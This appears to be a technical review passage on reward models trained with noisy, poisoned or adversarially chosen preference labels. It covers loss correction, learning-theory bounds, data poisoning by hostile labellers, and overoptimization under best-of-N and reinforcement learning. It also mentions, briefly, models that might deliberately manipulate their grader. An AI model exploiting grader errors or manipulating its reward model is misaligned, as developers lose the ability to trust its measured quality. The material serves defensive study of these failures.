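At 25% noise, the score matched the clean baseline on RM-Bench but fell by 3.9 points on RewardBench, although Afsharrad and colleagues describe performance at this level as matching the baseline. The fall may not be reliable. When they instead moved labels up or down by one level, the RewardBench average was higher with all labels moved (84.6) than with 75% moved (80.8). More noise should not raise the score, so differences of about 4 points can probably arise by chance.

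The one-level shifts did little harm overall. Afsharrad and colleagues credit their method, which learns where one level ends and the next begins. Another, simpler reason may be that a one-level shift can turn a slight preference into a tie but never reverse it.

### When a grader memorizes wrong labels

Noise weakens the training signal, but a grader with enough capacity can also learn the wrong labels themselves. Suppose that 20% of labels are flipped and a grader copies the label of the most similar training pair. Even if similar pairs always have the same right answer, this grader is wrong on 20% of new pairs. A grader that takes a majority vote among the five most similar pairs is wrong on 6%, but it cannot reproduce all its training labels.

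Making a grader larger can reduce its error even when labels are noisy. Error often falls as a model grows, rises near the size at which it can just fit every training label, and then falls again, a pattern called double descent. Near the point of exact fit, few settings of the parameters reproduce all the labels, and those settings may make the model's output change sharply around the wrong ones. A much larger model can fit the same labels in many ways, and training tends to find a smoother one.

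Label noise raises the peak in error, as *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (2025) notes in its review of double descent. *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks* (2020) explains this by splitting error into bias, which falls steadily as model size grows, and variance, which rises and then falls. The variance is usually too small to interrupt the decline in total error when labels are clean, but wrong labels increase the variance enough to produce a visible peak.

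*Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) finds the same curve in networks trained on modular arithmetic with some wrong labels. Small networks often gave the true answer to a training question whose label was wrong, because they could not memorize the exceptions. Networks large enough to fit the training data exactly memorized every wrong label, but among these, larger networks still did better on new questions. Stronger regularization, which penalizes large weights, helped when memorization was harmful.

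The structure of a network can also prevent memorization. Some of these networks treated their two inputs identically, so they could not memorize different labels for the same pair in opposite orders. A reward model cannot fit a cycle of preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, but this does little to prevent memorization because typical preference data use each answer only once and so contain no cycles.

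Fitting n noisy labels takes roughly n parameters, but Bubeck and Sellke proved in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021) that fitting them with a function that changes slowly takes about n × d, where d is the dimension of the input. More precisely, a function with p parameters that fits the labels must have a maximum rate of change at least of order √(nd/p).

The proof depends on isoperimetry, a property of some high-dimensional distributions that makes any slowly changing function nearly constant on most inputs. The probability that a given function of this kind matches n random errors therefore shrinks exponentially with nd/L². The number of distinguishable functions in a class with p parameters grows exponentially with p, so one of them is likely to fit the errors only if p is at least about nd/L².

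Fitting the labels of 80,000 comparisons would take about 80,000 parameters, and fitting them smoothly would take about 330 million if the grader's internal state has 4,096 dimensions. An 8-billion-parameter grader has far more than either. But text may not satisfy isoperimetry, and *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) argues that fewer parameters can sometimes be enough when data does not satisfy it. The original theorem covers squared error, though *Does Order Matter* (2026) cites an extension to common classification losses. The theorem gives a necessary condition for a smooth fit, but meeting it does not guarantee that training finds one, or that a smooth fit is accurate on new pairs.

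None of the double-descent experiments above trained a grader on preferences, and graders may behave differently because they often see each comparison only once. In Afsharrad and colleagues' experiment, the grader had about 920,000 parameters per label and made five passes over the data. When all the labels were random, it barely improved even on its training set. A grader large enough to memorize wrong labels may therefore not do so in a normal amount of training.

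### Correcting the loss

If the flip rate is known, a developer can correct the training loss for it. Chowdhury and colleagues propose

corrected loss = [(1 − e) × loss(label as given) − e × loss(label reversed)] / (1 − 2e).

Suppose the true label on the train question is *a*. The loss is then 0.29 with the true label and 1.39 with the reversed one. If labels are flipped with probability e = 0.2, the corrected loss is −0.08 when the recorded label is right and 1.75 when it has been flipped. The average of these, weighted by 0.8 and 0.2, is 0.29, the same as the grader's loss on the clean label.

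The correction removes the bias, but the grader still needs more data because the corrected loss varies more as flips become more common. For this gap, its standard deviation is 0.73 at 20% flips and 2.7 at 40%. The corrected loss can also be negative, and a grader can lower it without limit by widening the gap on a label it has already fitted. A grader with enough capacity can therefore reduce its corrected loss by memorizing every label, right or wrong. Chowdhury and colleagues' theory excludes this by assuming bounded scores.

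Another problem is that e has to be estimated. If the true rate is e but the developer assumes ê, the probability that minimizes the expected loss is

(observed probability − ê) / (1 − 2ê).

The table shows the result for two pairs when the true flip rate is 20%.

| Assumed flip rate | Fitted probability, true value 0.75 | Fitted probability, true value 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| 10% | 0.69 | 0.87 |
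| 20% | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| 30% | 0.88 | 1.24 (impossible) |
| 40% | 1.25 (impossible) | 1.97 (impossible) |

Underestimating e leaves the score gaps too small, which is a mild failure. Overestimating it can require a probability above 1, which no score can produce, so training pushes the gap towards infinity. As the overestimate grows, this happens first for the clearest pairs. If all careful labellers agree on a pair, any overestimate will cause it.

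Preference data alone are not enough to estimate e. An observed probability of 0.65 could come from labellers who split 65–35 and make no mistakes, or from labellers who split 75–25 and mistakenly record the opposite choice 20% of the time. Chowdhury and colleagues tune e by cross-validation. A developer could also estimate it by including pairs with an obvious right answer and counting how often labellers get them wrong, although people may make more mistakes on harder pairs.

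The correction can work well when its assumptions hold. Chowdhury and colleagues tested it on the task of writing positive film reviews, after flipping 40% of the labels in the dataset. Training against a corrected reward model gave an average true reward of 0.94, compared with 0.78 without the correction and 0.99 with clean labels. But the flips were uniform and the researchers knew the rate.

*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates a flip probability for each example instead of assuming a uniform rate. Labels with an estimated flip probability of 0.5 have no effect on training, and the method can reverse labels with a higher one. Fujisawa and colleagues object that under the corrected loss, a label keeps some influence however low a probability the model gives it. Their alternative reduces a label's influence towards zero as that probability falls. This relies on the model giving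 wrong labels a very low probability, which is reasonable for obvious pairs. On the train question, a vote for *b* has a probability of 0.25 even without slips, so the method cannot distinguish a slip from a minority opinion. If the model is confidently biased, the method could also discount correct labels.

### Noisy test labels

Errors in test labels make a grader look worse than it is. Suppose 20% of the test labels are flipped and a grader is right on 90% of pairs. It agrees with the label when both are right or both are wrong, so its measured accuracy is

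0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

If 20% of the test labels were flipped at random, a perfect grader would score 80%, and graders with true accuracies of 90% and 95% would score 74% and 77%. In general, if a fraction e of the labels is flipped, differences in accuracy between graders are multiplied by 1 − 2e, and telling two graders apart takes roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many test pairs as it would with error-free labels.

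If a quarter of the HH-RLHF test labels are wrong, a perfect grader would score 75%, and the 4.5-point fall that Wu measured with 30% of training labels swapped corresponds to a true fall of 9 points. DeBERTa's accuracy of about 67% with no swaps would correspond to a true accuracy of about 84%.

These conversions assume that the grader's errors are independent of the labellers'. A grader trained on labels from the same people may share their mistakes, such as a preference for long answers. If it does, it agrees with many of the wrong test labels, so its true accuracy is lower than the conversion implies, and its measured score could exceed the supposed ceiling.

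Collecting several labels for each test pair raises the maximum score a grader can get. If three labellers each make independent errors 20% of the time, their majority vote is wrong on 10.4% of pairs, and the grader with 90% accuracy scores 82% instead of 74%. But if all three mistake the same invented reference for a real one, a majority vote does not correct the error.

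## Labels and target functions chosen by an adversary

Random labelling errors are spread across all kinds of outputs, so correct labels still outnumber wrong ones almost everywhere. An adversary can instead put the errors where they do the most damage. Few labellers are hostile, but a guarantee against the worst pattern of errors also covers patterns that arise by accident, such as a mistake that many labellers share.

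Theorists study adversaries with different powers:

- One kind chooses the whole target, meaning the right verdict on every output, before training begins.
- Another kind leaves the target alone but corrupts a fraction of the training examples.
- A third kind chooses each label after seeing the grader's earlier verdicts.

A larger grader helps slightly against an arbitrary target function. It cannot reduce error below the limit set by corrupted examples, and it can do worse than a smaller grader against an adversary that adapts.

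### Matching an arbitrary target

An adversary can label n outputs good or bad in any of 2^n patterns. B bits can specify at most 2^B different graders, so when B is less than n, some patterns match none of these graders exactly.

Allowing a fraction q of the verdicts to be wrong, where q is at most one half, gives each grader more room. The number of patterns that differ from its verdicts in at most qn places is at most 2^(nH(q)), where

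H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

is the binary entropy, which rises from 0 at q = 0 to 1 at q = 1/2. All the graders together therefore come close enough to at most 2^(B + nH(q)) patterns. Covering all 2^n of them requires

B/n ≥ 1 − H(q).

For example, ten outputs can be given binary labels in 1,024 ways, and five bits can describe 32 graders. Each grader makes at most one mistake on 11 of these labelings, so at most 352 labelings have a grader that does this well. If the adversary picks any other labeling, every grader makes at least two mistakes.

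If B = n/2, H(q) must be at least 0.5, so the worst-case error is at least 11%. If B = n/10, H(q) must be at least 0.9, so the worst-case error is at least 32%, compared with 50% for guessing.

A target chosen by coin flips is about as hard as one chosen by an adversary. *The Cost of Compression* (Wang, Xu and Guo, 2026) treats a model's memory as a compressed copy of its training labels. For two equally likely labels, its bound on average error is the same as the counting bound, and good codes come arbitrarily close to it as n grows. Such codes do much better than storing some labels exactly and guessing the rest, which has an error of 25% at B = n/2 and 45% at B = n/10.

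The bound hardly matters for a training set. The labels of 80,000 comparisons take 80,000 bits to store. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) measured a capacity of 3.5 to 3.6 bits per parameter in language models, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) measured about 0.8 in small transformers trained on random labels. At those rates, between 22,000 and 102,000 parameters would be enough to memorize the labels, and graders usually have billions.

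A grader's size severely limits its worst-case accuracy over all the outputs it might see. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion possible three-token answers. A grader with 8 billion parameters of 16 bits each takes up 128 billion bits, or about a thousandth of a bit per answer. Its worst-case error is at least 48.1%, and doubling its size lowers that bound only to 47.3%.

### Structured targets and new outputs

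The bound does not apply to real standards because they are not arbitrary. If the developers' standard is one of 2^s possible rules, s bits are enough to identify it, however many outputs it applies to. For example, a few lines of code can check that an arrival time equals the departure time plus the length of the journey, and the same code works for any number of answers about train arrival times.

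Song and Ye trained small transformers on division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around at a prime such as 113. By their capacity estimate, memorizing the 6,328 training answers for that prime would take about 55,000 parameters. The smallest models that got nearly everything right, including questions not in their training data, had slightly fewer parameters than that. These models must have encoded something more compact than a list of answers, but the capacity estimate is too rough to determine how much more compact.

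A grader can also match a list perfectly without having learned anything about other outputs. A proof in *An Exponential Improvement on the Memorization Capacity of Deep Threshold Networks* (2021) uses a large table in which each row is a function and each entry is a coin flip. If the table has enough rows, for any n inputs and any labels, some row matches all the labels. For 80,000 of those three-token answers, the proof requires so many rows that naming one takes about 80,022 bits, only 22 more than the labels themselves. But the other entries in the matching row are coin flips, so a grader that used that row would be right on half of new answers.

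The usual measure of this kind of flexibility is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of outputs that a class of graders can label in every possible way. It cannot exceed B, because labelling d outputs in all 2^d ways takes 2^d different graders. If the VC dimension is d, getting within ε of the best grader in the class takes on the order of d/ε² random examples. Ignoring constants, ε = 0.05 requires 400 examples when d = 1 and 400,000 when d = 1,000.

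When the target is arbitrary, adding parameters does not reduce the grader's error on outputs it has not seen. If the training set covers half of all outputs and B is half the number of training labels, the average error is at least 0.5 × 11% + 0.5 × 50% = 30.5%. Unlimited capacity would lower this only to 25%.

When the target has structure, extra capacity can let a model memorize the training set before it generalizes. Song and Ye's smaller models generalized as soon as they fitted the training set, even when they had enough capacity to memorize it. For many primes, larger models memorized the training answers first and learned to answer new questions later, a delay called grokking. Memorization sped up more than generalization as the models grew.

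### Corrupting a fraction of the examples

Suppose now that the target is simple, but an adversary controls part of the training data. Each example is genuine with probability 1 − h. With probability h, the adversary replaces it with any output and any label, knowing the target and everything the learner has done so far. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, prove that no learner can then guarantee an error below

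h/(1 − h).

The limit is 11% when h is 10%, 25% when h is 20%, and 50% when h is a third.

The proof constructs two targets that produce identical data. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 answers labelled good or bad, 900 genuine and 100 from the adversary. One hundred of the genuine answers contain a long list of references, and the learner doesn't know in advance whether the standard accepts such answers.

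If the standard rejects answers with references, the 100 genuine ones are labelled "bad", and the adversary adds 100 similar answers labelled "good". If the standard accepts them, the adversary adds 100 labelled "bad". Either way, the training set contains 800 ordinary answers and 200 with references, and half of those 200 are labelled "good" and half "bad". Because the training data are the same, the learner has to produce the same grader, so under one of the two standards the grader is wrong on 100 of the 900 genuine answers, or 11%.

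A million examples would have the same proportions, so more data doesn't help. A larger grader doesn't help either, because the trick works for any class of targets that contains two such standards. In general, the adversary needs as many fake examples as there are genuine ones in dispute. If the disputed answers make up a share ε of the genuine ones, then h = (1 − h)ε, or ε = h/(1 − h). Kearns and Li's own proof uses four kinds of example because they measure error on good and bad examples separately.

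A grader that grades answers with references by coin flip would have an expected error of only 5.6% under either standard. Kearns and Li remark that their results also hold for randomized graders, but this example suggests that the exact limit does not. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* that randomized rules can improve on that limit.

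The limit is also hard to reach. A grader that nearly minimizes its disagreements with a large enough sample has an error below ε if the corruption rate is below ε/4. At 2% corruption, this guarantees an error of about 8%, while the limit is just over 2%. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* proves that getting close to the limit takes more data for larger classes. If the corruption rate is Δ below the highest rate compatible with an error of ε, a class of VC dimension d needs on the order of

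ε/Δ² + d/Δ

examples. With ε = 0.1 and Δ = 0.01, that is about 1,100 examples when d = 1 and 101,000 when d = 1,000.

An adversary that sees the whole dataset before choosing which examples to corrupt can do more damage. Blanc and colleagues call this nasty noise. Under it, the limit for a grader that doesn't randomize is 2h. If 200 of 1,000 genuine answers contain references, the adversary can relabel 100 of them, leaving the 200 evenly split between the two labels. This again corrupts 10% of the data, but the grader's error is now 20%.

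Both models are closely related to data poisoning, the deliberate corruption of training data. Someone who can add examples to a dataset resembles the malicious adversary, and someone who can edit the finished dataset resembles the nasty one. Blanc and colleagues point out that contradictory examples can help the learner. If the target is fixed and the same output is labelled both good and bad, the adversary must be responsible for at least one of the labels. Contradictions in preference data are weaker evidence of tampering, because honest people often disagree.

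### Corrupting labels but not outputs

The malicious adversary is powerful because it chooses outputs as well as labels. Suppose instead that developers assign outputs to labellers at random, and a fraction h of the labels come from hostile labellers who control only their own labels. The adversary can no longer add 100 answers with references. It can reverse at most a fraction h of the labels on such answers, so if h is below one half, most of those labels are still honest.

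This is equivalent to Massart noise, in which every output has its own unknown flip probability between zero and some maximum below one half. *Learning Noisy Halfspaces with a Margin* (Chandrasekaran, Kontonis and colleagues, 2025) places it between uniform flips, where every output has the maximum flip probability, and a harder model in which the adversary chooses which labels to change. Massart noise is also weaker than malicious noise. A grader with enough capacity, data and computation can recover the target under Massart noise, whereas some error remains under malicious noise.

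Methods designed for uniform flips often rely on a single known noise rate, as the corrected loss in the previous section does, whereas the rate under Massart noise can vary between outputs. Efficient methods for Massart noise also have weaker guarantees, even though no output has more noise than under uniform flips and some have less. Suppose labellers are wrong 30% of the time on the tenth of outputs that are technical and 1% of the time on the rest. A perfect grader would disagree with 3.9% of the labels. For a grader that thresholds a weighted sum, *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos, 2019) gave the first efficient method with any such guarantee, but the guarantee is only that disagreement will be at most slightly above the maximum rate of 30%.

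*A Near-optimal Algorithm for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas and Zarifis, 2025) cites strong evidence that no polynomial-time method can guarantee better, but it reduces the amount of data needed. Its method needs about 1/(γ²ε²) examples, where γ is the smallest distance between any example and the boundary separating good from bad, and ε is the allowed excess over the maximum rate. The best earlier efficient method needed about 1/(γ⁴ε³). With γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 40,000 examples instead of 80 million. With unlimited computation, 2,000 examples would be enough to bring disagreement close to 3.9% rather than 30%. These guarantees cover the worst possible distribution of outputs, so training on real data may do much better.

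Massart noise assumes that each output has one right label. With preferences, hostile labellers can reverse a close pair even if they are a small minority. If a share P of honest labellers prefer the better answer and hostile labellers always vote against it, its share of the votes is (1 − h)P. The majority flips when

P < 1/(2(1 − h)).

When h is 20%, the adversary reverses every pair on which fewer than 62.5% of honest labellers prefer the better answer. Uniform flips at the same rate would reverse none.

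The margin condition of Luo and colleagues, described in the previous section, limits how many prompts are this close. If its constant c is 1, the best answer is within 12.5 points of an even split on at most 12.5% of prompts when a = 1/2, and on at most 1.6% when a = 2/3. Clear preferences therefore protect against both hostile labels and estimation error. A larger grader does not protect against hostile labels, since it would learn the reversed majority more accurately.

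### Easy pairs and hard pairs

Wu reversed 30% of the labels in HH-RLHF, choosing either the pairs with the highest margins (easy) or those with the lowest (hard). The table shows how often DeBERTa, the smaller grader, preferred a different answer when trained on the altered labels than when trained on the original ones.

| Labels reversed | Test preferences that changed |
|---|---|
| 30% at random | 20% |
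| 30%, easy pairs | 23% |
| 30%, hard pairs | 40% |
| 50% at random | 44% |

Reversing the hard pairs did almost as much damage as randomizing all the labels. If DeBERTa had learned the wrong answer on hard pairs and the right one elsewhere, about 30% of its preferences would have changed, so the damage must have spread to other pairs. The signal also nearly disappeared in the larger grader, Gemma. Wu concludes that structured corruption is far more harmful than uniform noise, but this holds only for hard pairs, since reversing easy pairs was barely worse than reversing pairs at random.

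It is unclear why reversing the close pairs did more harm. The result fits the idea that close preferences are fragile, but the calculation above doesn't explain it, because Wu reversed every label in the chosen group instead of outvoting honest labellers. Going by the training loss, reversing easy pairs should do more harm, since the gradient from a reversed label is 0.98 if the true gap in scores is 4, but only 0.55 if the gap is 0.2. Wu suggests that close pairs supply most of the learning signal. That is true of correct labels, for which the gradient is 0.02 at a gap of 4 and 0.45 at a gap of 0.2. The experiment is worth repeating on other datasets with a different way of ranking the pairs.

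Errors may be concentrated on hard pairs even without an adversary. Wu falsely told language-model judges that they had chosen the other answer. The judges were more likely to accept this when their original choice had disagreed with the human label, which Wu treats as a sign of a weak preference.

Training methods that resist corruption work best on easy pairs. Hölder-DPO, the method of Fujisawa and colleagues from the previous section, multiplies each label's influence on training by p^γ. Here p is the probability the model assigns to the label, and γ is a positive constant the developer chooses (unrelated to the distance above). The table shows the effect on a reversed label when γ = 1.

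| True score gap | Ordinary pull | Pull with the added factor |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 1.1 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.25 |

The method removes nearly all the influence of a reversed label when the pair is obvious, but only half when the pair is close, so an adversary can get around the method by reversing labels on close pairs. If Wu's result holds more widely, corruption also does the most harm on those pairs.

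The method can still help with ordinary labelling mistakes. It estimates the share of flipped labels without a clean validation set and ranks examples by how likely they are to be mislabelled. When Fujisawa and colleagues removed the suspected mislabels from HH-RLHF, several alignment methods performed better.

This method's theory assumes that the model class contains the true preferences, which favours larger models. But a larger model can also memorize flipped labels and give them a high probability, in which case the added factor no longer suppresses them.

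### Labels chosen in response to the grader

In the cases so far, the grader learns from a dataset and is then put to use. Suppose instead that it learns in rounds. In each round, an adversary presents an output, the grader predicts its label, and the adversary reveals the correct label. The adversary can choose each label in response to the grader's predictions, as long as at least one target function fits all the labels revealed so far.

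In a very simple class of graders, each output has a score between 0 and 1, such as the share of its claims that have a source, and each grader accepts the outputs that score at or above its threshold. This class has VC dimension 1, because a threshold can accept or reject any single output but cannot accept the lower-scoring of two outputs and reject the higher. The class is easy to learn from random examples. The threshold must lie between the highest score labelled bad and the lowest score labelled good, and if scores are uniformly distributed, that gap averages about 2% of the range after 99 examples.

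An adaptive adversary can make the grader wrong every time. It first shows an output with a score of 0.5. If the grader accepts it, the adversary labels it bad, which means the threshold must be above 0.5, and next shows an output with a score of 0.75. If the grader rejects it, the adversary labels it good and next shows one with a score of 0.25. Each mistake halves the range of possible thresholds but never empties it, so the mistakes can continue forever. The final target is in the class and agrees with every label, so neither label noise nor approximation error causes the mistakes. If the adversary had to fix each label before seeing the grader's verdict, a grader that randomizes could limit its errors to half the rounds on average, but no grader could guarantee fewer.

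A mistake tree describes the adversary's options. Each node is an output, with one branch for the label "good" and another for "bad". A class of graders shatters the tree if every path from the root to a leaf matches the verdicts of some grader in the class. The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest complete tree that the class shatters. The adversary can force one mistake per level of this tree by always taking the branch that contradicts the learner's verdict. If the target is in the class, a suitable learner never makes more mistakes than the Littlestone dimension.

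With thresholds 1, 2, 3 and 4 and whole-number scores, the tree has two levels. An output with a score of 2 separates thresholds 1 and 2 from 3 and 4, and a second output separates the remaining pair. *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?* (2026) uses the same splitting argument for any finite number of thresholds. Each level at best halves the number of thresholds left, so 1,000 thresholds have a Littlestone dimension of 9. Thresholds on the whole interval have an infinite Littlestone dimension, although their VC dimension is 1.

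Rounding the threshold to one of 1,000 values therefore reduces the number of mistakes an adversary can force from infinitely many to nine. More generally, a class of 2^B graders has a Littlestone dimension of at most B, because a learner can follow the majority verdict of all graders that fit the labels so far, and each mistake then rules out at least half of them. Extra capacity raises this limit, so if a small class already contains the target, a larger one only lets the adversary force more mistakes.

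When the target is not in the class, or the adversary gives inconsistent labels, the usual measure is regret, the number of mistakes the learner makes minus the number the best single grader in the class would have made on the same outputs. Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz, in *Agnostic Online Learning*, extended Littlestone's theory to this case and showed that the lowest regret a learner can guarantee over T rounds is at least of order √(dT) and at most of order √(dT log T), where d is now the Littlestone dimension. Alon, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification*, removed the logarithm from the upper bound, so the lowest guaranteed regret is of order √(dT).

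This creates a trade-off like the one between approximation and estimation error. Suppose that the best grader in a class with d = 9 is wrong on 5% of outputs, and the best in a class with d = 900 is wrong on 2%. Ignoring constants, the guarantees are:

| Rounds | Mistakes with d = 9 | Mistakes with d = 900 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 500 + 300 = 800 | 200 + 3,000 = 3,200 |
| 1,000,000 | 50,000 + 3,000 = 53,000 | 20,000 + 30,000 = 50,000 |

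The larger class has the better guarantee only in the longer run. If d is infinite, the bound guarantees nothing.

The adversary in the threshold example also needs precise control over the outputs. After ten mistakes, the possible thresholds span less than a thousandth of the interval, and an output with a random score would rarely fall in that range. *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning* (2025) studies adversaries that can choose only from a restricted set of distributions over outputs. For classes of VC dimension 1, a learner succeeds roughly when those restrictions stop the adversary from building a large threshold problem like this one.

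## What happens when outputs are selected or trained to score highly

When a developer averages a grader's scores over many outputs, scores that are too high and scores that are too low largely cancel out. This stops happening when the developer keeps only the highest-scoring outputs. An output can score highly because it is good or because the grader overrates it, and the more outputs the developer chooses from, the more overrated the top one tends to be.

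### Keeping the best of N answers

In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one that the grader scores highest. Suppose the quality of the answers follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and each score is the answer's quality plus an independent normal error with standard deviation s. The scores have variance 1 + s², of which quality supplies 1, so answers with a score of x have an average quality of x/(1 + s²). The highest of 100 scores lies on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, at 2.51√(1 + s²). The selected answer therefore has an average quality of

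2.51 / √(1 + s²).

Under the same assumptions, pairwise accuracy is 1/2 + arcsin(1/√(1 + s²))/π.

| Standard deviation of error | Pairwise accuracy | Winner's average score | Winner's average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 2.51 | 2.51 |
| 0.5 | 85% | 2.80 | 2.24 |
| 1 | 75% | 3.55 | 1.77 |

In the last row, half of the winner's score is error. The grader is still useful, since its choice from 100 answers is about as good as a perfect grader's choice from 16. Choosing from 10,000 answers raises the winner's quality to 2.72. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) proves the formula for average quality at a given score and points out that, with errors of this kind, this average always rises with the score. Stricter selection therefore never lowers the winner's average quality.

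Quality can fall if a grader occasionally makes huge errors. Suppose a second grader scores every answer exactly right, except that it adds 10 points to one answer in 1,000, chosen at random. Its pairwise accuracy is 99.9%. The table compares the winner's average quality under the two graders.

| Answers to choose from | Normal errors, 75% accuracy | Rare huge errors, 99.9% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
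| 10 | 1.09 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 1.37 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 1.50 |

Among 1,000 answers, there is a 63% chance that the second grader overrates at least one, and an overrated answer wins whatever its quality. Quality recovers slightly at 10,000 because about ten answers are overrated and the grader picks the best of them. If the errors had no maximum size and a much heavier tail than quality, the winner's quality would not recover and would drift back towards that of a randomly picked answer.

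It would not fall below that level, however, as long as the errors are independent of quality, because improving an answer would then always raise its chance of winning, whatever errors the grader makes. Selection does harm only if the grader overrates bad answers in particular. If the extra 10 points went to answers with a quality of −2, the winner among 10,000 would almost always be one of those.

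A learned grader can pick a worse answer when it has more to choose from. Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 12 million parameters to select answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Given ten answers, it picked "A sponge". Given 100, it picked one about a tornado's swirling air, which a much larger reference model rated well below the sponge. Given 30,000, it picked a pothole, which the reference model rated slightly above the sponge. Results for single questions are this erratic, so a trend appears only in averages over many questions.

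### The overoptimization curves of 2022

Gao and colleagues measured those averages for reward models of different sizes. Because human labels would have cost too much, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores, called the gold reward, as true quality. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, with the higher-scoring answer always marked as preferred. The researchers trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these labels, then optimized a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either best-of-N or reinforcement learning.

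They measured how far optimization had moved the model by KL divergence, the average logarithm of how much more probable the optimized model's outputs have become. For best-of-N it is log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 3.6 for 100 answers and 5.9 for 1,000. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold reward followed

- d(a − bd) for best-of-N, and
- d(a − b log d) for reinforcement learning,

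where the coefficients a and b depend on the proxy and on the method.

For best-of-N, the slope of the curve is a − 2bd. The gain therefore peaks at d = a/(2b), where it is a²/(4b), and is back to zero at d = a/b, twice as far out. (A caption in the paper gives a/(2b) as the maximum gold score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b − b log d. The peak is at

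d = e^(a/b − 1),

where the gain is b × e^(a/b − 1), and the gain returns to zero at e^(a/b), about 2.7 times as far out.

Gao and colleagues chose these formulas because they fitted the data. They settled on the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to N = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it cannot be right near the start of training.

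In the example with normal errors, the winner's quality is close to 1.3d/√(1 + s²), which is linear in d, so ordinary random error lowers a and leaves b at zero. Gao and colleagues attribute b mainly to outputs unlike those the proxy was trained on. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps.

Larger proxies had a smaller b under both methods. The coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count, except that in reinforcement learning a single value of a fitted every proxy size. A small change in b can matter a great deal in reinforcement learning because b appears in an exponent in the formula for the peak's position. For example, if a = 1 and b falls from 0.4 to 0.3, the peak for best-of-N moves out by a third and becomes a third higher. For reinforcement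 learning, the peak moves from d = 4.5 to 10.3, and the gain there rises from 1.8 to 3.1. Because a is the same for every proxy in reinforcement learning, they all give the same gain at d = 1, so in this formula a larger grader helps by allowing optimization to continue longer before it does harm.

More training data also gave higher gold rewards and less overoptimization, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the same data made little difference. Training a proxy four times on the same 2,000 comparisons gave a validation loss of 0.684, compared with 0.686 for training on them once, 0.655 for training on 8,000 different comparisons, and 0.693 for guessing.

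Making the optimized model larger had surprisingly little effect on the gap between proxy and gold reward, or on the KL divergence at which gold reward peaked. Both were almost the same for a model with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion, although the larger model started from a higher gold reward and gained less. This is weak evidence because it comes from only two model sizes. The experiments also didn't cover models that deliberately manipulate their grader. Gao and colleagues thought the systems of the time couldn't do this, and warned that the curves might no longer hold once models could.

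A common precaution is to subtract a penalty for KL divergence from the reward. In these experiments the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early, because it did not raise the gold reward reached at any given divergence. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on the training settings. KL divergence is also a poor way to compare methods, since reinforcement learning diverged far more than best-of-N for the same improvement.

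Collecting new labels and retraining the proxy during optimization looks more promising. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k and the coefficients stay the same, the total gain is

k × (d/k) × (a − b log(d/k)) = d(a − b log d) + bd log k.

With a = 1, b = 0.3 and d = 10, four rounds would raise the gain from 3.1 to 7.3. The second figure is probably too high, because the formula fails at short distances and so cannot hold for many short rounds.

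All these results treat the gold model as the truth, so they measure only the harm from a proxy's failure to match its labels. A real reward model is also affected by the gap between its labels and true quality, so optimizing against it can go wrong in ways the curves do not show.

### A budget set by the number of comparisons

Gao and colleagues found no tidy rule for how the coefficients depend on the amount of training data. In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues proposed one for the gain itself. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the largest achievable gain in gold reward is of order

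√(min(log M, K)).

Their theoretical model has a large pool of possible answers, whose rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. Before optimization, the language model chooses among the relevant answers without any information about their rewards. The upper limit on its gain is

σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

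and the proof treats the two quantities in the minimum separately.

The first part, on the KL budget, follows from a standard inequality. When a probability distribution moves by a KL divergence of K, the new average of any quantity is at most K plus the logarithm of the original average of the quantity's exponential. If the quantity is t times the reward's deviation from its original mean, for any positive t, that logarithm is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t shows that the average reward rises by at most K/t + tσ²/2. This limit is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

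The other half of the limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the labels give no information about any others. Only the compared answers relevant to the prompt, about 2pM on average, can offer an expected gain. The best of m independent normal draws is on average at most σ√(2 log m) above the mean, which leads to this half of the limit.

Aouad and colleagues show that a learner can get close to the limit by taking about √(2M) answers and comparing every pair once. This uses at most M comparisons and reveals the full ranking of those answers. The learner then picks the highest-ranked relevant answer, or the best of a random subset if the KL budget is too small. When M is large, the gain is smaller than the upper limit by a factor of about √2, because the logarithm of √M is half that of M. With noisy Bradley-Terry labels, the gain grows at the same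 rate, with a constant that depends on the noise.

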